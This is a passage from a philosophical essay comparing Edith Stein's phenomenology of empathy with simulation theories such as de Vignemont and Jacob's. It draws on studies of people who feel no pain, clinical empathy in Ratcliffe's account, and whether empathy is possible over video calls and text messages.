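6. So nobody has to choose between the two uses of the word, and Stein's account has room for what is right in each.

The first four claims don't depend on Stein. Someone who accepted them could just give the two phenomena different names. Dullstein thinks this would create a false choice, because the same person can move from one phenomenon to the other.

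She has good evidence for the first claim. Zahavi wrote in 2010 that he would use "empathy" for how we understand other people "at the most basic level". He said he was following a recommendation of Stein's, but Stein had asked only for one name to cover our grasp of every kind of mental state in others, which leaves open how well we have to grasp them.

For the second claim, Dullstein cites de Vignemont's statement that empathy gives us access to other people's mental states "from a first-person perspective". She also cites Jacob's 2011 distinction between using simulation to explain mindreading and using it to explain empathy. He considers simulation essential only to empathy.

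Zahavi had suspected something similar, writing in 2011 that the two sides seemed to be "to some extent talking at cross purposes". He did not object to Jacob reserving the word "empathy" for a narrow class of experiences, though he thought this departed from how Lipps, Husserl and Stein had used it.

### The circularity objection

Dan Zahavi and Søren Overgaard raised a more serious objection in *Empathy without isomorphism* (2012). As Dullstein reports it, they start from de Vignemont's claim that empathy should enable us to understand what others feel. But the ascription condition requires the empathizer to understand this already, so empathy would presuppose what it is supposed to provide.

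Dullstein replies that "understanding" has two senses. The ascription condition requires an initial awareness of the feeling, whereas empathy is supposed to provide an enhanced understanding of it. Empathy can require the first without circularity, just as understanding a poem requires understanding its words.

Dullstein's reply works if de Vignemont meant the enhanced kind of understanding. De Vignemont made her claim in a 2006 paper with Tania Singer, several years before the five conditions took their final form, and Dullstein says explicitly that her reply assumes the two papers agree.

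The enhancement may be knowledge of what the other person's state is like. According to Petraschka and Werner, in *Empathic Understanding* (2023), some philosophers hold that imagining the state vividly teaches us this, and not just that she is in it. This would break the circle, because the mother of the injected boy could know that he is in pain and still learn something about how the pain feels.

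Petraschka and Werner also doubt that knowing what a state is like helps us understand why someone is in it. But when Stein's empathizer turns from her friend's joy to the exam, much of what she learns is the reason for that joy. So Stein may agree with de Vignemont and Jacob that empathy can enrich our understanding of a feeling, but have a different kind of enrichment in mind.

### The angry colleague in three steps

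The example of the woman who came out of her manager's office red-faced shows how the accounts are supposed to fit together. Suppose the man at the next desk sees that she is angry, and she then tells him what the manager said. The table gives each side's name for what he does at each of Stein's steps.

| Stein's step | What the man does | Zahavi | De Vignemont and Jacob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | He sees that she is angry | empathy | standard mindreading |
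| Fulfilling explication | He follows her anger to the manager's remark, which begins to look outrageous to him too | a deeper understanding that builds on empathy | empathy, if he comes to feel some of her anger |
| Comprehensive objectification | He turns back to her anger and sees why it is so fierce | part of the same deeper understanding | no separate name |

A later passage in Stein's dissertation supports this arrangement. She writes that I project myself into the other person's living body and "carry out the experience already co-given to me as empty with its countenance". The anger is first given as empty with the face, and I then carry out the experience. Kąkol (2019), in *On Empathy. E. Stein and R. Ingarden vs. Cognitive Psychology*, notes how close this comes to the imitation theory Stein had rejected some sixty pages earlier.

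Svenaeus finds Stein ambiguous about whether the first step is enough for empathy. Her definition of empathy seems to require only that step, but she later stresses that following in the other person's footsteps is what distinguishes empathy from other experiences. If we take the later emphasis as her considered view, what Zahavi calls empathy is only a preliminary to it. Dullstein can point to Stein's remark that people often stop after the first step, which suggests that they have at least begun to empathize.

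Another difficulty comes from Husserl, on whom Zahavi relies heavily. As Jardine reads him, Husserl thinks we understand the other person "without further ado" as someone concerned with things in the world, rather than first perceiving a feeling and only later discovering that it is directed at something. Zahavi might therefore object to having his account confined to the first row of the table. But the man at the desk can see at once that the woman is angry about something without knowing what, so he still has plenty to find out in the second step.

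The arrangement suits anger better than it suits de Vignemont and Jacob's example of a boy in pain. Stein's second step leads from the other person's experience to what that experience is about, but the boy's mother does not seem to turn from his pain to anything else. De Vignemont and Jacob say that her experience is directed toward him. Dullstein thinks Zahavi takes such remarks too literally, and that they mean only that the empathizer is willing to share the other person's experience. That reading seems too weak, since de Vignemont and Jacob also say that what the mother imagines would be false if her son were not in pain, and a willingness to share can't be true or false.

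Dullstein herself points out that Stein's empathizer is drawn into her friend's joy, whereas de Vignemont and Jacob's empathizer starts the imagining herself. This difference is smaller than Dullstein suggests, because de Vignemont and Jacob liken such imagining to absent-minded foot-tapping and say that people can rarely start it at will. A better contrast is that Stein's empathizer keeps checking her understanding against the other person's words and gestures, while de Vignemont and Jacob's account does not require the mother to look at her son again once she has begun to imagine his pain.

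### What sharing a feeling contributes

The third claim in Dullstein's argument, that the richer understanding presupposes a first awareness, is plausible in its own right. Petraschka and Werner describe someone who wants to know how another person feels just before an oral exam. She can imagine that person as nervous or confident, but she needs some other information to decide which is right.

It is less clear that de Vignemont and Jacob accept the claim. They write that sharing another person's state "must to some extent contribute to" understanding that person's experience. Dullstein can take this as a remark about the richer understanding. But de Vignemont and Jacob later say that their definition of empathetic pain "tackles a more fundamental issue", our ability to ascribe pain to other people. Ascribing pain to someone means becoming aware that he is in pain, which is the role Dullstein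 gives to Zahavi's kind of empathy. De Vignemont and Jacob's summary of their paper also describes awareness of another's pain as part of empathetic pain, rather than as something that comes before it.

On this more ambitious reading, simulation and direct perception are again competing accounts, and the circularity objection applies once more. The mother's feeling is supposed to make her aware of her son's pain, but she seems to know about it before she feels anything.

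Dullstein's reading therefore gives de Vignemont and Jacob a more defensible theory than the one they state. It fits Jacob's distinction between mindreading and empathy, and they would not need to explain how a feeling of one's own could reveal somebody else's. But they would have to give up the claim about ascription. Dullstein reconciles Zahavi's account with a modest version of theirs, which they hold in some passages and go beyond in others.

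### Disagreements that remain about the first awareness

Even if de Vignemont and Jacob accept the modest version, their term in the first row of the table, "standard mindreading", still differs in meaning from Zahavi's "empathy". Zahavi means that the man sees the woman's anger, whereas de Vignemont and Jacob describe standard mindreading as coming to believe that someone is in a certain state. Jacob also argued in 2011 that seeing expressive behaviour is not the same as seeing an emotion.

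Jacob and Zahavi disagree about how the man becomes aware of the anger, but not about simulation, which Jacob does not consider essential to mindreading. The two theories are still compatible. Dullstein notes that the joint paper deliberately leaves open how the empathizer first learns of the other person's state, so someone could accept all five conditions and agree with Zahavi about the first step.

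Distinguishing two roles for empathy does not reconcile Zahavi with Goldman and Gallese. Dullstein says that her argument concerns one simulation theory among several, and that Goldman and Gallese, like Zahavi, use "empathy" for the way we first become aware of someone's experience. Goldman thinks the man ascribes anger to the woman because something like anger has arisen in him, while Zahavi thinks he can see her anger without that. If anything, the distinction makes it clearer that these accounts compete to explain the same thing.

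Petraschka and Werner report that many philosophers now distinguish low-level empathy, which is recognizing a mental state face to face, from high-level empathy, which involves imagining it. They list theory theory, simulation theory and perception theory as the three main accounts of the low-level kind. For the high-level kind, the dispute is only between theory theory and simulation theory. This is roughly the division of labour that Dullstein proposed, though philosophers still disagree about which of the three accounts explains low-level empathy.

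Gallese's theory may allow a different compromise, in which the brain's simulation is part of how the man sees the anger. Some phenomenologists have gone further and welcomed the discovery of mirror neurons. Helena De Preester restated the idea behind mirror neurons in Husserl's terms, so that the sight of another person's body is mapped onto the way we feel our own. In his essay on Husserl and Gallese, Zahavi asks whether the evidence supports such a link. In *Self and Other* (2014), he again discusses whether the phenomenological analyses agree with findings about mirroring.

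How far Zahavi could compromise depends on which of two claims he is making. Dullstein observes that when Zahavi argues against simulation, he says that we can perceive other people's mental states, so we don't need a simulation to get from what we perceive to what they feel. When critics object that a mental state is very unlike a house or a tree, he makes the weaker claim that we experience other people's states in some way, though not as we experience our own. The weaker claim is easier to combine with Stein's account, since she was reluctant to call empathy perception. But it gives him less reason to dismiss simulation, because a simulation theorist can offer to explain how we experience the woman's anger.

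### Descriptions and mechanisms

Dullstein concludes that the two sides do not disagree about the mechanism of empathy, but Stein was not describing a mechanism. In a footnote that Kąkol quotes, Stein left it to psychologists to explain what mechanism is at work when we empathize and how each of us acquired it while growing up.

Kąkol concludes that phenomenology and cognitive psychology are complementary. His example is a driver who sees from the gauge that the car has run out of petrol. The driver isn't aware of reasoning from the position of the needle, though he might suspect on reflection that he did. In the same way, the man at the desk could experience the woman's anger as simply there while his brain reaches that result by something like inference.

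If so, showing that Stein's second step leaves room for simulation is not enough to reconcile the two accounts. De Vignemont and Jacob claim that the empathizer runs part of her own pain system off-line. Stein could be right that another person's experience draws us in, even if the brain does this in a quite different way. The evidence for their claim therefore has to come from experiments, which so far give it mixed support.

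Zahavi doesn't think that describing experience can be neatly separated from finding mechanisms. The philosopher Shannon Spaulding had argued that theory theory and simulation theory are claims about subpersonal processes, not about what our experience of other people is like. Zahavi replies that a mechanism has to explain something, and that we can't judge how well it does so until we have carefully described what it is supposed to explain.

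This seems right, but Zahavi draws a stronger conclusion from it. Theorists usually introduce inference or simulation to explain how we get from meaningless facial movements to an emotion. If the face already looks angry when we first become aware of it, he says, we should reconsider mechanisms designed to bridge "a nonexistent gap". But the gap is missing only from the man's experience. Some process in his brain still has to get from the light that reaches his eyes to the angry face he sees. Zahavi mentions a similar reply and says only that such processes have not been the main target of his criticism.

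Descriptions of experience can still rule out some theories. Stein objected to imitation theories because their implications didn't match her description of empathy. Her objection also counts against any version of Goldman's theory in which the man must notice anger in himself before he recognizes it in the woman. It doesn't help us choose between theories in which the whole process happens outside experience.

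### Two senses of "experience"

Both sides say that empathy is an experience and contrast it with merely knowing what someone feels. Dullstein ends her paper by asking what they mean by this and leaves the question open.

For de Vignemont and Jacob, empathy is an experience because it feels like something. The mother's empathetic pain hurts, whereas a belief that her son is in pain need not feel like anything. For Stein, empathy is an experience because it presents the other person's mental state to us. It is the most concrete and vivid evidence we can have of that state, and it reveals more of the state as we keep watching and following. Someone who learns from an office rumour that a colleague is furious doesn't experience her fury in Stein's sense until he meets her.

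Some of the confusion comes from translation. Stein uses *Erlebnis* for anything a person lives through, such as a pain or a joy, and *Erfahrung* for the kind of experience that acquaints us with something. The standard English translation of her dissertation renders *Erlebnis* as "experience" and *Erfahrung* as "perception", while Dullstein uses "mental state" and "experience". Stein calls empathy an experience in the sense of *Erfahrung*, so an English reader who takes "experience" to mean a feeling will think she is closer to the simulation theorists than she is.

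The difference affects what people can empathize with. De Vignemont and Jacob restrict empathy to feelings, while Stein has no reason to. A teacher watching a pupil do long division may see her realize that she forgot to carry the two. For Stein, the teacher can empathize with that realization. De Vignemont and Jacob would call the teacher's insight mindreading, although Dullstein notes that beliefs could also count as experiences in their sense if having them feels like something.

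The two accounts also conflict over what the empathizer feels. If the mother's pain really hurts, she is feeling it here and now, so Stein would call it primordial and would not count it as empathy. For this reason, Dullstein expects Stein to have reservations about de Vignemont's talk of a first-person perspective, which suggests having the other person's state as if it were one's own. De Vignemont and Jacob could answer that imagined pain is only a rough copy of pain, but they still require the empathizer to be in some affective state, which Stein's main description of empathy does not.

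Suppose the same teacher sees another pupil freeze at the blackboard. She can tell that he is panicking, notices that he keeps glancing at two boys sniggering in the back row, and understands how the next half-minute looks to him. After thirty years in classrooms, she feels calm. On de Vignemont and Jacob's account, she has not empathized with him, because she is not in any state like his.

On Jardine's reading of Stein, the empathizer has gone through all three steps, but on Dullstein's she has missed the second because she has not relived the panic. If Jardine is right, the reconciliation can't simply identify de Vignemont and Jacob's empathy with Stein's second step. Dullstein could still say that sharing a feeling is one way of taking that step, and that some people, or the same people at other times, take it without sharing the feeling.

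## Patients who feel no pain and clinicians facing unfamiliar illness: empathy without a matching experience

The calm teacher has presumably panicked before, so she may understand her pupil by remembering what panic is like. People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt most kinds of pain, so they have no such memories of them. In this rare hereditary condition, the thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals do not work properly, and some patients injure themselves badly as children. If understanding someone's pain means producing a copy of it, these patients should find other people's pain difficult to understand.

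Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared patients with this condition to people who feel pain normally. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, there were twelve patients, and none of them flinched or grimaced at long pinpricks, hard pinches or a temperature of 50°C. They did three main tasks:

1. They read about events such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt.
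2. They judged from people's faces whether they were in pain.
3. They watched clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, and rated the pain from 1 to 10. The clips did not show the injured people's faces or let the viewers hear them cry out.

The patients did about as well as the other participants on the first two tasks. But they gave the accidents lower ratings, disagreed more about them and found them less upsetting to watch.

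A likely explanation is that people learn from others that dentists' drills hurt, and a face in pain looks much the same whatever the cause. Nobody tells you how much it hurts to land on your back from a skateboard, but most people can judge this from their own falls. The clips came from a website of amusing accidents, and presumably nobody had asked the people who fell how much it hurt. So the patients' lower ratings were not necessarily less accurate than other viewers' ratings.

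The result for faces challenges simulation theorists who think we recognize a feeling in a face by coming to have it ourselves. But the test measured how readily the patients saw pain in a face, not how quickly, so they may have used a slower method than other people.

Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also tended to see more pain, both in the faces and in the accidents. The other participants showed no such link. Danziger and his colleagues conclude that people can empathize with pain without a normal experience of it, but may greatly underestimate it unless they are empathic enough to compensate for lacking that experience. With only twelve patients, the link could be partly due to chance. The questionnaire measures how much people tend to feel what others feel, so the patients who saw more pain also tended to report sharing other people's feelings more.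 This does not fit well with the idea that they judged pain through detached mindreading.

### Pain areas in people who feel no pain

In 2009 Danziger and colleagues scanned 13 patients who feel no pain and 13 people who feel pain normally while they watched injuries and faces in pain. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that the insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex responded in both groups. Danziger told Science News that his team had expected a huge difference between the groups (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*).

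Danziger's team did find two smaller differences between the patients and people with normal pain. In people with normal pain, activity in the insula and cingulate rose with bodily arousal, but in the patients it did not. In the patients alone, empathy scores correlated with activity in midline brain areas that people use to take another's perspective. The team suggest that the insula and cingulate respond to how upsetting the scene is, and that the patients may relate the injuries to emotional pain of their own.

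*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* suggests another explanation, that the patients worked out what the other person was going through and this activated the insula and cingulate. It also mentions that a brain may develop differently if it receives no pain signals. All these explanations allow that the patients were upset, but none requires them to have felt anything like the pain of a crushed finger.

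De Vignemont and Jacob reply in a footnote that the patients did feel pain on some occasions, such as during migraine attacks. The affective part of their pain system is normally active during a migraine, and the patients could have run it off-line when they saw someone cut a finger.

The reply has some factual support. Jarrett writes that the patients had never felt pain, but the 2006 paper describes such patients only as "largely deprived" of the pain that injuries commonly cause. The reply also fits de Vignemont and Jacob's view that empathetic pain has no particular location. If the empathizer shares only the unpleasantness, it may not matter that she has felt it in her head and the other person feels it in a finger.

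But this makes the similarity condition much weaker. If the unpleasantness of a migraine is similar enough to that of a cut finger, it is hard to see why the unpleasantness of grief should not be. De Vignemont and Jacob want to keep bodily pain apart from other kinds of distress, so they would have to say that a patient who had felt grief but never had a migraine could not empathize with someone who cut a finger. Researchers could test this by comparing patients who have had migraines with patients who have never felt any pain. If both groups responded alike, memories of migraine could not explain their responses.

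*Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* discusses patients who feel no pain alongside people born without a limb. When people born without a limb see pain in the limb they lack, brain areas for emotion become active, but those for bodily sensation do not. The paper describes both groups as feeling distress at an injury without the bodily signals that normally cause it, and counts this as a form of empathy. But pity can be distressing too, so the patients' distress does not show that they shared the pain, even in the thin sense that de Vignemont and Jacob's reply requires.

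### A painful touch and a painless needle

In *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety studied people who had felt pain before but had to imagine it in a situation that would not hurt them. They scanned 23 volunteers who looked at photographs of a needle piercing a hand or a cotton swab touching it. The volunteers believed that some of the hands belonged to patients with a rare neurological disease, who felt pain from the swab and a light touch from the needle. The other hands supposedly belonged to patients with ringing in the ears, who reacted to both as anyone would. The volunteers were asked to imagine what each patient felt.

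De Vignemont and Jacob rely on an experiment involving patients who felt pain from a swab but not from a needle. When the swab hurt a patient, observers' insula and cingulate responded much as they did when the needle hurt an ordinary patient. De Vignemont and Jacob report no response to the painless needle, and they consider the experiment the most conclusive evidence that empathetic pain is directed at the other person.

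The original results are more mixed. For the neurological patients, the painful swab did produce more activity in the volunteers' brains than the painless needle. But the needle still produced more activity in the insula and cingulate than an equally painless swab on an ordinary patient, and the volunteers found it more distressing and rated it as more painful. On some trials, they saw a face and had to decide whether its expression matched what the patient felt. The table shows how often they were wrong.

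| | Needle | Swab |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patient | 3% (painful) | 0.6% (painless) |
| Neurological patient | 8.7% (painless) | 2.7% (painful) |

The pain areas seem to have responded only when the volunteers considered what the needle would do to someone. In a separate test, the volunteers only checked the photographs for oddities, such as a needle without a tip, and none of these areas responded. Lamm and colleagues suggest that the activity may reflect working out whether the needle hurts, whatever the answer. This would explain the scans, but not why the volunteers were more distressed. They probably first reacted as they would to their own injection and then had to correct themselves. An area involved in holding back responses was also more active, especially in volunteers who described themselves as good at taking other people's perspectives.

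Simulation theorists can welcome the swab result because it suggests that people can attach a familiar feeling to an unfamiliar cause. It doesn't show that people need to simulate to understand such a patient, since the experimenters had told the volunteers to imagine the pain. The match was also incomplete, because the brain area that registers touch on the volunteers' own hands responded more strongly to a needle in an ordinary patient than to the swab that hurt a neurological one.

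### Asking instead of assuming

Lamm's volunteers knew from the start how the patients differed from them, but a clinician usually has to find out. The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe bases an account of empathy on how doctors and therapists describe doing this. In *Empathy without Simulation*, he holds that empathy begins with openness to how another person's experience may differ from one's own, and can then continue as an exploration of those differences.

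Openness takes some effort because we normally assume that we share a great deal. If you run into a friend in town, you assume she knows what buses are for and that people pay for what they take from shops. Empathizing with someone requires suspending some of these assumptions, and how many depends on the person. With a friend, you may only need to wonder whether a missed bus matters more to her than it would to you. Someone who is severely depressed may have lost any sense that things could get better. Ratcliffe, in *Empathy and Psychiatric Illness*, quotes a patient who had lost "something that people don't even know is". A clinician who has never thought of this sense as something a person could lose won't think to ask about it.

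In the exploration, the clinician listens, asks questions and offers suggestions that the patient can correct. Together they build a story that connects the experience with the rest of the patient's life. Ratcliffe compares this to looking at a painting while a guide talks about it. As you keep looking, you notice things you had missed, and the painting comes to look different. He thinks a person's story can likewise change how we experience her, not just add to what we know about her. Awkwardness can help too. If the conversation keeps faltering, the clinician may feel how far apart the two of them are, and this feeling can guide the next question.

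Simulation is optional here. A clinician may ask herself how she would feel in the patient's place, and the answer may suggest possibilities, but she still has to find out whether any of them is right.

Ratcliffe also claims that openness alone can amount to empathy, before any exploration. His evidence is that patients are sometimes moved when someone asks about their experiences, and feel that the person empathizes with them. This seems to count too much as empathy. A patient can feel respected by a doctor who asks a good question and then fails to understand the answer. Ratcliffe could reply that a doctor who realizes "she is unlike me in this respect" already understands something about the patient. That is true, but it is not much understanding. We also can't judge from clinicians' descriptions of their own work how well they understood their patients.

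### Ratcliffe and Stein

Ratcliffe says his account complements the phenomenological approach, and he names Stein as one of its sources. The table sets his stages beside her three steps.

| Stein's step | The nearest stage in Ratcliffe's account | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| The friend's joy appears in her face | The clinician stops assuming that the patient's experience is like her own | Openness doesn't require any particular feeling to be visible |
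| The empathizer follows the joy to the exam | The clinician explores the experience with the patient | The patient helps, and the clinician keeps attending to her |
| The empathizer turns back to the joy and understands it better | The clinician sees how the experience fits into the patient's life | The experience may have changed in the meantime |

Ratcliffe and Stein disagree about the first step because Ratcliffe thinks it is too easy. We can grasp a stranger's expression as we pass her in the street, and he doesn't want to call that empathy. Stein would probably say that we have begun to empathize but gone no further.

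Stein's second step seems to conflict more sharply with Ratcliffe's view. Ratcliffe denies that two friends visiting a museum together are empathizing, since they attend to the exhibits and not to each other. Stein's empathizer also attends to something other than her friend, the exam. But she attends to it as something her friend is happy about, while the museum visitors may just be looking at a vase. If one of them tried to see why the vase meant so much to the other, Ratcliffe could presumably count that as empathy.

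The difference in the last row matters most for illness. A patient who feels cut off from everyone may feel less so once she realizes that somebody understands this. The clinician's empathy then changes the patient's experience, so the clinician's own state can't simply be a copy of a fixed one. Stein's description doesn't exclude this, but it mainly covers what the empathizer grasps, with little about how her friend responds.

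Ratcliffe criticizes phenomenologists for concentrating on a perception-like state and neglecting the longer process. The criticism is fairer of Zahavi than of Stein, who described a process herself. Ratcliffe and Stein largely agree about simulation, and he quotes her remark that when empathy fails, thinking about one's own experience can "make up the deficiency".

### Whether exploring is a way of simulating

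A simulation theorist can accept nearly everything Ratcliffe says about listening and still deny that it replaces simulation. On this view, the clinician learns by listening how the patient differs from her, and can then correct what she imagines. Hayakawa and Miyahara consider and reject this answer in *Anchoring Empathy in Receptivity*. They also discuss the philosopher Amy Coplan, a simulation theorist who already requires empathizers to set aside their own beliefs and values. If she is right, openness is part of simulating well.

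Hayakawa and Miyahara's main example is Pat, who is recovering from a heart attack. Her nurse, Nate, expects her to be pleased that she can soon start rehabilitation, but she shows no interest. He asks what is wrong and learns that she is afraid of another attack and angry with a doctor who dismisses her worries. They argue that Nate does more than imagine how the hospital seems to Pat, because he comes to believe that the doctor has let her down. In a second version, he imagines her frustration accurately but dismisses it as an overreaction. They think he fails to empathize in this case, even though his simulation succeeds.

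The second version shows at most that simulation is not enough for empathy, which de Vignemont and Jacob already accept. The first doesn't clearly show that empathy is possible without simulation. An administrator who read Pat's written complaint might also conclude that the doctor had let her down, without empathizing with her. So Nate's change of mind can't be what distinguishes him from the administrator, and a simulation theorist will say that the administrator lacks an imaginative grasp of how Pat feels.

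Ratcliffe's stronger argument is that some experiences can't be simulated. In some psychiatric illnesses, other people seem dead to the patient, as if they had no inner lives. A clinician who reproduced this experience would lose her own sense of the patient's mind and could no longer ascribe any experience to him. If she simulated the illness without this loss, she would miss the most important part of what he experiences.

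One could reply that imagining a state falls short of reproducing it. You can imagine being too drunk to follow a conversation while still following the one you are having. This seems right, so the clinician can use her imagination even here. But she can do so only if she keeps the imagined state from affecting how she treats the patient, and the better she does this, the less her state resembles his. The reply therefore preserves a role for imagination but somewhat weakens the case for the isomorphism condition.

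Ratcliffe accepts that exploration draws on imagination, but he points out that much imagining does not recreate anybody's experience, as when someone pictures a city after an earthquake. A clinician may similarly imagine how a patient's fear of crowds would affect her working day without feeling any fear. He and the simulation theorists disagree about whether such imagining must at some point produce a state like the patient's. Lamm's experiment can't settle this because all the participants were told to share the patients' feelings.

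### "I know just how you feel"

A matching experience may help people empathize even if they don't need one. Ratcliffe accepts that having grieved often helps people understand another's grief, and that some could not have understood it otherwise. But he also imagines someone who lost a parent years ago and says to a newly bereaved person, "I know just how you feel; one of my parents died too." The bereaved person may well feel that nobody has listened. The speaker has treated all such losses as alike, or has put her own grief in place of the other person's.

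Her experience could have helped her here by suggesting a question. She might remember how odd it was to clear out the house, and ask whether the other person has had to do that yet. The other person may answer that the house was no trouble and the worst part was the telephone no longer ringing on Sundays.

Lamm's volunteers, who knew from experience that injections hurt, similarly made the most mistakes about patients whom the needle did not hurt. They did better with patients who found a swab painful, perhaps because they had no strong reaction of their own to overcome. The patients who feel no pain, by contrast, had no painful falls of their own to go by when they judged the accidents. They were less likely to project too much pain onto the gymnast and more likely to miss some of the pain the gymnast felt.

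Having suffered doesn't always make people more responsive to others' suffering, either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that participants who found their own chronic pain most unpleasant tended to score lowest on a scale of concern for others (a correlation of −0.62). This doesn't show that the unpleasantness reduced their concern. Concern is also closer to sympathy than to empathy, so these people may have understood other people's pain well but had little energy left to worry about it.

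## Absent people and fictional characters: whether empathy needs the other to be present

Lamm's volunteers never met the neurological patients whose pain they imagined. Many people would say we can empathize with someone we have only heard about, with the dead, and with characters in novels. Stein disagrees because she thinks empathy begins with perceiving a living body.

Four situations show where the accounts part:

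1. A friend sits at her kitchen table with you, weeping because her father has died.
2. The same friend weeps while you talk to her on a video call.
3. Your brother writes you a letter about a neighbour of his, whom you have never met. She has wept for days because her father has died.
4. A character in a novel weeps because her father has died.

De Vignemont and Jacob write that empathetic pain "can be triggered by testimony". They hold that perceiving signs of someone's pain is neither necessary nor sufficient for empathizing with it. Dullstein explains in *Direct perception and simulation* that, for Stein, perception is necessary but not sufficient. It starts the process and corrects the empathizer when she misunderstands. In the table, "yes" means you can empathize in that situation if you meet the other requirements.

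| Situation | De Vignemont and Jacob | Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Friend in the room | yes | yes |
| Friend on a video call | yes | depends on whether you perceive her living body |
| Neighbour in a letter | yes | no |
| Character in a novel | yes, though their causal condition seems to exclude it | no |

### A feeling that nobody has

De Vignemont and Jacob mention empathy with a fictitious character only in passing, but it is a problem for their definition, which requires the target's feeling to cause the empathizer's. The neighbour's grief meets this requirement, because it led your brother to write the letter that made you sad. The character doesn't exist, so her grief can't cause anything. If anything caused your sadness, it was the author's decision to write the scene.

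De Vignemont and Jacob describe a similar case. If you vicariously imagine someone in pain and, as a result, wrongly ascribe pain to her, you have what they call an illusory experience of empathetic pain, which you couldn't distinguish from real empathetic pain. But the reader of a novel is under no such illusion, since she knows that nobody has died.

Lamm's volunteers come closer, although they ascribed pain because of what the experimenters had told them rather than what they imagined. They believed the patients were real, but the hands were only said to belong to people with the disease, so presumably no patient's pain caused what the volunteers felt. The experiment de Vignemont and Jacob find most conclusive would then be a study of something close to illusory empathy. It can still be useful to them, because an illusion of someone else's pain can be directed at someone else.

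They could require instead that the empathizer's feeling come from her thought of the target's feeling. Smith's soundproof room example already required a similar change. They would also have to relax the revised ascription condition, since a reader can't be aware that a character's grief caused her own sadness if it didn't. With both changes, their account would cover all four situations.

### A friend on a screen

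Svenaeus points out that Stein's examples all involve someone the empathizer can perceive. She doesn't discuss paintings or photographs of people, although earlier German writers had used such examples to illustrate *Einfühlung*. But Svenaeus thinks her theory allows for empathy over telephone and Skype calls, in which you hear the other person live and may see her as well. If your friend bursts into tears during a call, you can go on to follow her grief to her father's death, as you could if you were in the room with her.

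His main argument is that a conversation is something two people do together. Each must feel and know that the other is taking part, which he thinks requires at least Stein's first step. So anyone who denies that we empathize on the telephone must also deny that a telephone call is a joint activity.

This argument seems to prove too much. Two people playing chess by post are also doing something together, and each knows the other is taking part, but neither perceives the other. If their awareness of each other counts as empathy, letters are enough for empathy, which Stein denies. If it doesn't, a joint activity doesn't have to involve empathy. A simpler reason for including telephone calls is that you can hear your friend sobbing.

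Osler (2024), in *Taking empathy online*, defends empathy over video calls using the phenomenologists' distinction between the objective body and the lived body. A tailor who measures someone's waist attends to her objective body. Someone who sees her sadness in her tears attends to her lived body, the body in which she acts and expresses herself. Osler argues that the lived body extends beyond the skin. You can hear a person's anger when she yells at you down the stairs, and if someone shakes a real fist and a prosthetic one at you, you see the annoyance in both. So you can still perceive your friend's lived body when she is miles away.

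One might object that on a video call you see only an image of your friend. Husserl thought that looking at a photograph of a child differs from seeing a child in at least three ways:

- You don't take the child in the picture to be actually there.
- The garden in the picture has its own space and time, separate from the wall on which the picture hangs.
- You can't look at the child from behind, and you don't expect the child to move or speak.

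Osler replies that none of this clearly applies to a video call. You experience your friend as real and as living through the same moment as you. She can walk out of view or turn her laptop round to show you the rest of the room. Osler concludes that the screen is more like a window than a photograph. The screen mediates your perception of your friend, but that perception is still direct, because you don't have to infer or simulate what she feels.

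The comparison with a window is convincing, but Osler weakens it by adding that seeing someone on Skype may be "some kind of illusion" with the same structure as ordinary perception. She takes this idea from Husserl's remark about panoramas and the cinema. Cinema audiences, however, can have such an illusion when nobody is there, and looking through a window involves no illusion.

You still perceive less of a person on a video call than when you meet face to face. Osler and Zahavi (2022), in *Sociality and Embodiment*, note that you usually see only her head and shoulders, so you miss much of how she moves. In a room you can step closer if you can't see her face well, but on a call you are limited to the picture you get. You also can't make eye contact, wipe away her tears or feel her body shaking. Osler and Zahavi argue only that online contact is not equivalent to meeting in person, and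 they don't try to settle how far it is disembodied.

Most of these limits affect how well you perceive your friend and what you can do for her, but you still perceive her. Osler similarly says that blind people can hear anger in a voice and deaf people can see it in a face. She also cites experiments in which people recognized some emotions from point-light displays, which show a moving body as only a few dots. A poor connection makes mistakes more likely, and at some point you may see only blurred pixels. *The perceived object in media-based empathy* (2024), which applies Stein's account to such encounters, suggests that empathy through media is possible but differs in crucial ways from empathy in someone's physical presence.

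### From text messages to letters

The philosopher Thomas Fuchs takes a much stricter view. He argued in 2014 that people online increasingly deal with pictures and symbols instead of embodied persons. The other person then becomes "a product of my imagination", onto whom I project what I expect to find, whereas someone I meet face to face often surprises me.

Osler replies that anyone who has argued by text message knows that the other person's emotions can surprise us there too. This is a good reply to the claim that we meet only our own projections, but it doesn't show that we perceive the other person, because a bank statement can also surprise us.

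Osler thinks we can perceive emotions in text messages. In her example, Diego writes to her about his new partner, Carl, and she finds his excitement in the quick replies, the emojis and the wild punctuation. She relies on the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that speaking completes a thought rather than translating a finished one. Diego finds out how he feels about Carl partly by writing the messages. Osler concludes that his words are part of his experience, as Krueger and Overgaard say a smile is, and that someone who reads them perceives his happiness.

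This seems to stretch "perception" too far. People also work out their feelings by writing diaries, and it would be odd to say that a historian who reads a diary a century later perceives the writer's happiness. Osler limits her claim to texting, rather than letters and emails, because texting resembles conversation in its informal language and quick turns. But the pace of an exchange doesn't determine whether the words are part of the writer's lived body, so if Diego's messages are part of his, it is hard to see why a letter from him would not be.

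The delay raises a separate problem, because empathy, for Stein, is a present experience of what someone else is experiencing now. Osler considers three responses:

1. We could say that any delay longer than in a face-to-face meeting rules out empathy, but we would need a reason for drawing the line there.
2. We could drop the requirement that the other person's experience be present. You could then empathize with a friend by watching a recording of her the next day.
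3. We could examine how long the present lasts. Happiness goes on for a while, and what we experience as a delay depends partly on how soon we expect an answer.

Osler prefers the third response. It works well for a slow connection, since your friend will still be weeping half a second later. It works less well for a message you read three hours after it was sent, because Diego may have quarrelled with Carl by then and no longer be excited. You might then mistakenly experience his excitement as present.

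Even if Osler is right about texting, her argument doesn't cover the letter about the neighbour. At most, you would perceive your brother's feelings in what he writes. The neighbour has written nothing, and you know of her grief only because he describes it.

### Perceiving a character

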